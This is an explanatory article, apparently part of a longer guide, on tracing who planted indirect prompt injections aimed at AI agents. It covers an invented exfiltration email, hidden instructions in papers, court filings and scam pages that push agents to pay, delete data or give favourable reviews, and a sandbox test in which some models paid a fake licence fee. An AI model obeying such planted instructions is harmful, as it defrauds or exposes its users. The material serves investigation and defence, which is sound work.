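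Even a high figure shows only that E2 influenced the agent. The figure would be just as high if the agent had misread an ambiguous sentence from a genuine supplier. To call E2 an injection, the investigator has to show that the user never authorized the agent to follow the email's instructions about the finance records, and that someone wrote the sentence to make an agent send those records.

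## Identifying who planted the instructions

Replaying the agent can show that the sentence about audit copies caused the email at step 6, but not who put the sentence in E2. There may be no single answer, because different people can write an instruction, post it and gain from it.

### Five parties who may all differ

Suppose E2 came from the real mailbox of a real supplier, because someone had stolen a bookkeeper's password.

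| Party | In this version of the invented case |
|---|---|
| Author of the payload | A stranger who posted the sentence on a forum as an example |
| Account that sent or posted it | The bookkeeper's |
| Owner of the domain, site or repository | The supplier |
| Operator of the address that received the data | Someone who rented the "audit" mailbox |
| Whoever benefits | A rival firm that bought the finance records |

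An investigator who looked only at the sending account would accuse the bookkeeper, who is also a victim. One who started from the beneficiary would arrive at the rival firm, which might have bought the records without knowing how the seller got them. Investigators need separate evidence for each of the five parties, and often can't get all of it.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) is about a different task, tracing an agent to the person or company that operates it. That is easy in the invented case, since the company runs the agent itself. But if another agent planted the instruction, as hackerbot-claw apparently tried to do, an investigator who found the account that posted the payload would still need to find out who operates that agent.

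### What an email shows about its sender

Every mail server that handles a message adds a line to the top of the message's headers. The investigator can rely on the lines that the company's own servers added, but a sender can forge the earlier ones.

The headers usually also contain the results of three checks. SPF tests whether the sending server is on a list that the domain publishes. DKIM tests a digital signature added by the domain's mail system. DMARC tests whether at least one of these passes for the domain in the visible "From" line. If E2 passed DMARC, it very probably went through a system that the supplier had authorised. A valid DKIM signature normally covers the body too, so it would show that the sentence about audit copies was in the message when the supplier's system signed it.

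None of this identifies the person at the keyboard. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes an attack in which intruders take over an employee's mailbox and use the employee's Copilot to study the company and draft a message to the CEO. According to ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations*, the emails got past security systems because they came from genuine accounts and passed authentication. Copilot also imitated the employee's writing style, so a matching style is no longer good evidence of who wrote a message.

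The phishing email that Barracuda analysed in October is harder to interpret. Mascellino reports that its "From" and "To" addresses were the same mailbox, that it came from a public-sector domain and that it had a trusted spam score. An attacker could have taken over a public employee's account and sent the email from that account to itself, with the real targets in blind copy. The attacker might instead have forged the address, if the domain was badly configured. The authentication results could help separate these explanations, but neither explanation would identify the attacker.

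The next step for E2 would be to check the supplier's login records, which might show that someone opened the bookkeeper's mailbox from an unfamiliar place shortly before the email went out. An outsider can't see these records, so the investigator would need to ask the supplier, which has a good reason to look. The investigator should call a number the company already has on file, because the attacker may be reading the supplier's email.

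### Accounts, edits and signed commits

Many people may write on a single web page, so its owner may have had nothing to do with the payload. Jia and colleagues point out that finding the payload's exact position can reveal which comment or product review contained it, and so which user posted it.

That user's public profile may show the account's creation date, earlier posts and sometimes an edit history. The platform privately holds more useful records, such as the registration email address, login times and login IP addresses. It normally releases these only to the account's owner or under a legal order. Platforms delete such records after a while, so a victim's lawyer may want to ask the platform to preserve them before seeking an order.

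As the coding-agent cases showed, anyone can put any author name on a Git commit. A signed commit is better evidence, because only someone with access to the private key could have made the signature. But GitHub signs commits made on its website with its own key, so those signatures show only which account was logged in. A coding agent may also be able to sign with its user's key, so a valid signature could cover a change the user never read.

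### Domains and hosting

Anyone can look up when a domain was registered and through which company (the registrar). Since European privacy law tightened in 2018, the public record usually omits the name of a private registrant. The registrar still has the name the registrant gave, which may be false, and usually a payment record, which is harder to fake. It may disclose these to police or under a court order.

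Other public records can link one site to another. Certificate logs list the security certificates issued for public websites, and two domains on the same certificate often have the same operator. A shared IP address is much weaker evidence, because one server can host thousands of unrelated sites.

Some pages have no registrant of their own because they use a hosting company's domain. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, lists 16 addresses connected with injected instructions. Cloudflare hosted two of them on a domain it owns. A domain lookup for those two would return Cloudflare, so identifying the customer would require Cloudflare's account records.

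The same methods apply to the address that received stolen data, but that address may belong to someone other than the attacker. The attacker might have used a throwaway mailbox, a public service that records web requests, or another victim's server.

### Payment addresses

An attacker who wants money has to include somewhere to send it in the payload. Payment companies check their customers' identities, so a card-payment link can lead to a real person if the company cooperates. A victim who has already paid may find a merchant's name on the card statement.

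A payment link can help identify who planted the instructions. In one of Unit 42's cases, two websites contained hidden instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal, and the PayPal account had the same name as one of the sites. The site's owner is therefore probably the recipient, and PayPal should know who that is. The instructions were so crude that they could have been a joke.

Anyone can see every payment to an Ethereum address, but the public ledger contains no names. Investigators usually follow the money until it reaches a cryptocurrency exchange that has checked its customers' identities, then ask a court or the police to obtain the customer's record.

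| Record | Who holds it | Can an outsider get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original email with headers | The recipient's company | No, but the victim already has it |
| Login records for the sending mailbox | The sender's employer or mail provider | With the owner's help or a legal order |
| Edit history of a post or issue | The platform | Often, if the post is public and still exists |
| An account's IP addresses and registered email | The platform | Normally only under a legal order |
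| Date and registrar of a domain | Public registration record | Yes |
| Name and payment details of the registrant | The registrar | Usually only under a legal order |
| Certificates issued for a site | Public certificate logs | Yes |
| Owner of a card-payment link | The payment company | Partly, if a victim has a statement |
| Payments to a cryptocurrency address | Public ledger | Yes, but without names |
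| Owner of an account at an exchange | The exchange | Normally only under a legal order |

### Connecting separate sites

The payment scam in Mascellino's July report shows that public records alone can link injected instructions to an online account. Zscaler found a page posing as documentation for a Python library. Its hidden text told agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, and the page also offered the option of paying about 0.0012 ether to a fixed wallet. Zscaler connected the page to a GitHub account called Open-Agent-Utilities, which had ten repositories, each linked to a similar website.

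Unit 42's March report had already described one of the ten sites, a page that tried to make agents buy running shoes, as a separate case. The GitHub account links that page to the other nine sites, on subjects as different as restaurant bookings and visas, so a single operator is likely. Zscaler did not name anyone. GitHub, the domain registrars and the payment company would each have some of the information needed to identify the operator.

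Shared wording is much weaker evidence than a shared account. Microsoft (2026) found very similar instructions on the websites of 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, most of them presumably unrelated. The companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their pages. Clicking one opened an AI assistant with a prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

Microsoft traced the pattern to freely available tools that generate these buttons, including an npm package called CiteMET. An investigator who relied on the wording could have mistaken 31 users of the same few tools for one campaign.

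### Field studies of the live web

Security researchers have published several searches for injected instructions outside the laboratory. Most identify a group of websites or the type of actor responsible, and few identify a specific organisation.

| Study, all 2026 | What it examined | How far attribution went | Evidence that the payloads worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February | AI-related links in email over 60 days; 50 distinct prompts | 31 real companies, unnamed, and the tools behind the buttons | Results varied by assistant; no success rate |
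| Unit 42, March | Web pages in Palo Alto Networks' own data; 12 cases described | Websites and payment links | No confirmed success against ad reviewers |
| Google, April | A public archive of 2 to 3 billion pages a month | Types of author, mostly individual site owners | None reported |
| Zscaler, July | Two campaigns | A GitHub account, ten linked sites and a wallet | 4 of 26 models paid in a sandbox |
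| Barracuda, October | One phishing campaign, of unstated size | A public-sector sending domain | None reported |

Google's researchers, who had the largest sample, searched the archive for familiar phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. They then had Gemini judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and people checked the results. Most of the hits from a simple search were harmless because they came from research papers and articles about prompt injection.

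The genuine injections included pranks, attempts to promote a business, and text meant to keep AI systems away. A small number tried to steal data or delete files, and Google thought most of these came from individual site authors running experiments or playing jokes. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google doesn't give the number of pages. The archive omits most social media, so the study can't show what attackers do there.

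Unit 42 describes a more serious threat. It calls these attacks "no longer merely theoretical" and classifies attempts to delete data, 14.2% of the intents it found, as critical. But it rates severity by what the planter seemed to want, because it had little evidence of which attacks succeeded. A hidden comment with instructions for an AI system to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent would obey it. The most common intent, at 28.6%, was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output.

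Adding these counts together would count at least one page twice, because the running-shoe page appears in two of the studies. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes another study, by the security firm Forcepoint, from the same week as Google's. Forcepoint's study may include the same pages.

### Finding a payload and showing that it worked

None of the five studies identifies a victim whose agent carried out a harmful instruction. The closest case is Zscaler's test, in which models from Meta and Google paid for the fake licence key. Zscaler had given the test agent a payment tool with no spending limit, and no real money was involved. The test shows that the page could work on some models, but not that it worked on any agent outside the test.

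Later accounts can lose this distinction. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's report describes no such loss. The wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the small amount the page requested. Zscaler suggests the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier scams.

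Even a payment of exactly the right amount could have come from a person, because the page displayed the same payment options to human visitors. To show that an agent made it, an investigator would need the log of an agent that had read the page and then paid.

In Unit 42's most elaborate case, a page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advert. The advert was a scam, so the planter's motive is fairly clear. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working ad-review system.

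Someone who plants instructions can measure their success directly by having the agent report back. Monperrus (2026), in *Prompt Injection Experiment*, did this on a personal website for 11 days in April. The pages contained, in tiny white text, one of three instructions for the agent to open a particular address and give its name. A request with both the instruction's number and the agent's name counted as full confirmation. The site logged 59 requests, 11 of which came from testing and setup. An investigator working for a victim usually can't see the equivalent log, because the attacker runs the server.

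### Planters who signed their work

Attribution is much easier when the person who planted the instructions must give a name to benefit from them. The best-known example is from academic publishing. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions told AI reviewers to give positive reviews or leave out criticism, and most were in white or very small text.

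The papers' author lists don't show which co-author added the text or whether the others knew. If the co-authors wrote in a shared online editor, its edit history might show this. Whoever wrote the instruction may not have invented it. The Guardian linked the practice to a November 2024 social media post in which an Nvidia researcher suggested adding such a prompt.

A co-author at Waseda University in Japan told Nikkei that the text was a defence against "lazy reviewers" who used AI when they weren't supposed to. But a co-author at KAIST in South Korea called the insertion inappropriate and said their paper would be withdrawn.

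The Waseda explanation is partly plausible, since some conferences did ban AI reviewing. But an author who only wanted to catch reviewers using AI could have asked the model to include an unusual word in the review. An instruction to praise the paper also helps the author if the reviewer never notices it.

In August 2026 a judge in Connecticut found hidden text in a filing by a man who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… joke’s on you* identifies the judge as Walter Spader Jr. The text was in white 3-point type, according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026), and instructed any AI system reading it to side with the plaintiff. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) quotes a line asking a model to "aim to ensure remediation".

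Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* reports that odd white gaps revealed the plaintiff's injected text. The judge called the conduct "serious litigation abuse" and revoked the plaintiff's right to file electronically. *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Harris Beach Murtha, treats it as the first case of its kind in the country.

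The plaintiff had submitted the document, stood to gain from it, and had no lawyer who might have added the text. Someone could still have argued that the hidden text came from a template or software. But Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that the plaintiff responded to being caught by hiding more text, which made that argument much weaker.

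Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that lawyers were fined $16,000 over a filing after the court's own AI system flagged hidden text in it calling for only superficial legal scrutiny. As with the research papers, everyone who signs a document may share responsibility for it, even if only one of them typed the hidden text.

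The companies that Microsoft studied fall in between. Their prompts had to name the company they promoted, so the beneficiary is obvious. Microsoft concluded that every case involved a real business, not a criminal group. It doesn't report what the companies said in their defence, but the makers of the tools openly sell the practice as marketing, calling it an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". A company's managers might have installed a button without reading the prompt behind it.

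| Party | Connecticut filing | Recommendation buttons | Fake licence-key scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the wording | Probably the plaintiff | Possibly the tool's developer | Unknown |
| Account that posted it | The plaintiff's filing account | Whoever manages the company's website | A GitHub account and the sites' hosting accounts |
| Owner of the place | The court | The company | Unknown |
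| Operator of the receiving address | None | None | Holders of a card-payment account and a wallet |
| Beneficiary | The plaintiff | The company | Probably the same holders |

A company that finds one of these planted recommendations in an assistant's memory can trace it to its source. Microsoft suggests searching emails, chat messages and records of clicked links for URLs that open an AI assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". If an employee clicked such a link shortly before the memory appeared, that is good evidence that the instruction came from the link.

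### Evidence that leads to the wrong person

The owner of a page may be innocent even when the payload is in the main text. Most of Google's false positives were educational content, and an agent could in principle obey a command that an article quoted as a warning. Unit 42 evidently worried about this, since its report opens with a notice telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not follow the commands on it. A simple scanner might flag that notice as an injection too.

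Copied payloads create a similar problem. If E2 contained a sentence from a published exploit, a web search might lead to the researcher who wrote it. That would show where the attacker had been reading, but it wouldn't make the researcher a suspect. Unit 42 found that the writer of the fake advert had labelled the hidden layers in the page's code, the simplest as "Layer 1". Labels like these could help match the page to others, either because the same person wrote them or only because they were made from the same template.

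Researchers' test pages can look like attacks. Monperrus's site used invisible text and tried to make agents contact a server. It also chose one of three instructions at random, so an investigator who reloaded the page might find a different payload from the one in the log. In that case, the innocent explanation is easy to accept because the request was harmless and the site had a named owner who later published the results.

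A project that only claims to be research is harder to judge. Anand describes a repository whose guidelines begin with a hidden comment inviting AI agents to contribute. Below it, a visible notice describes the project as an academic study and the advertised rewards as symbolic. Anyone could write such a notice, so an investigator would want to know which university was responsible and whether an ethics board had approved the work.

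Attackers can also plant false clues. The second campaign Zscaler described used a fake website for DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site's hidden metadata named the real DeBank domain as the publisher. The attacker presumably wanted to win an agent's trust, but an investigator who believed the metadata would have blamed DeBank.

The beneficiary can also be a false clue. Anyone, including a competitor who wants to get a company into trouble, can make a link that tells an assistant to recommend that company. Microsoft's cases are more convincing because the buttons were on the companies' own websites. If the only copy of such a link came in an email from a stranger, the company it promotes might know nothing about it.
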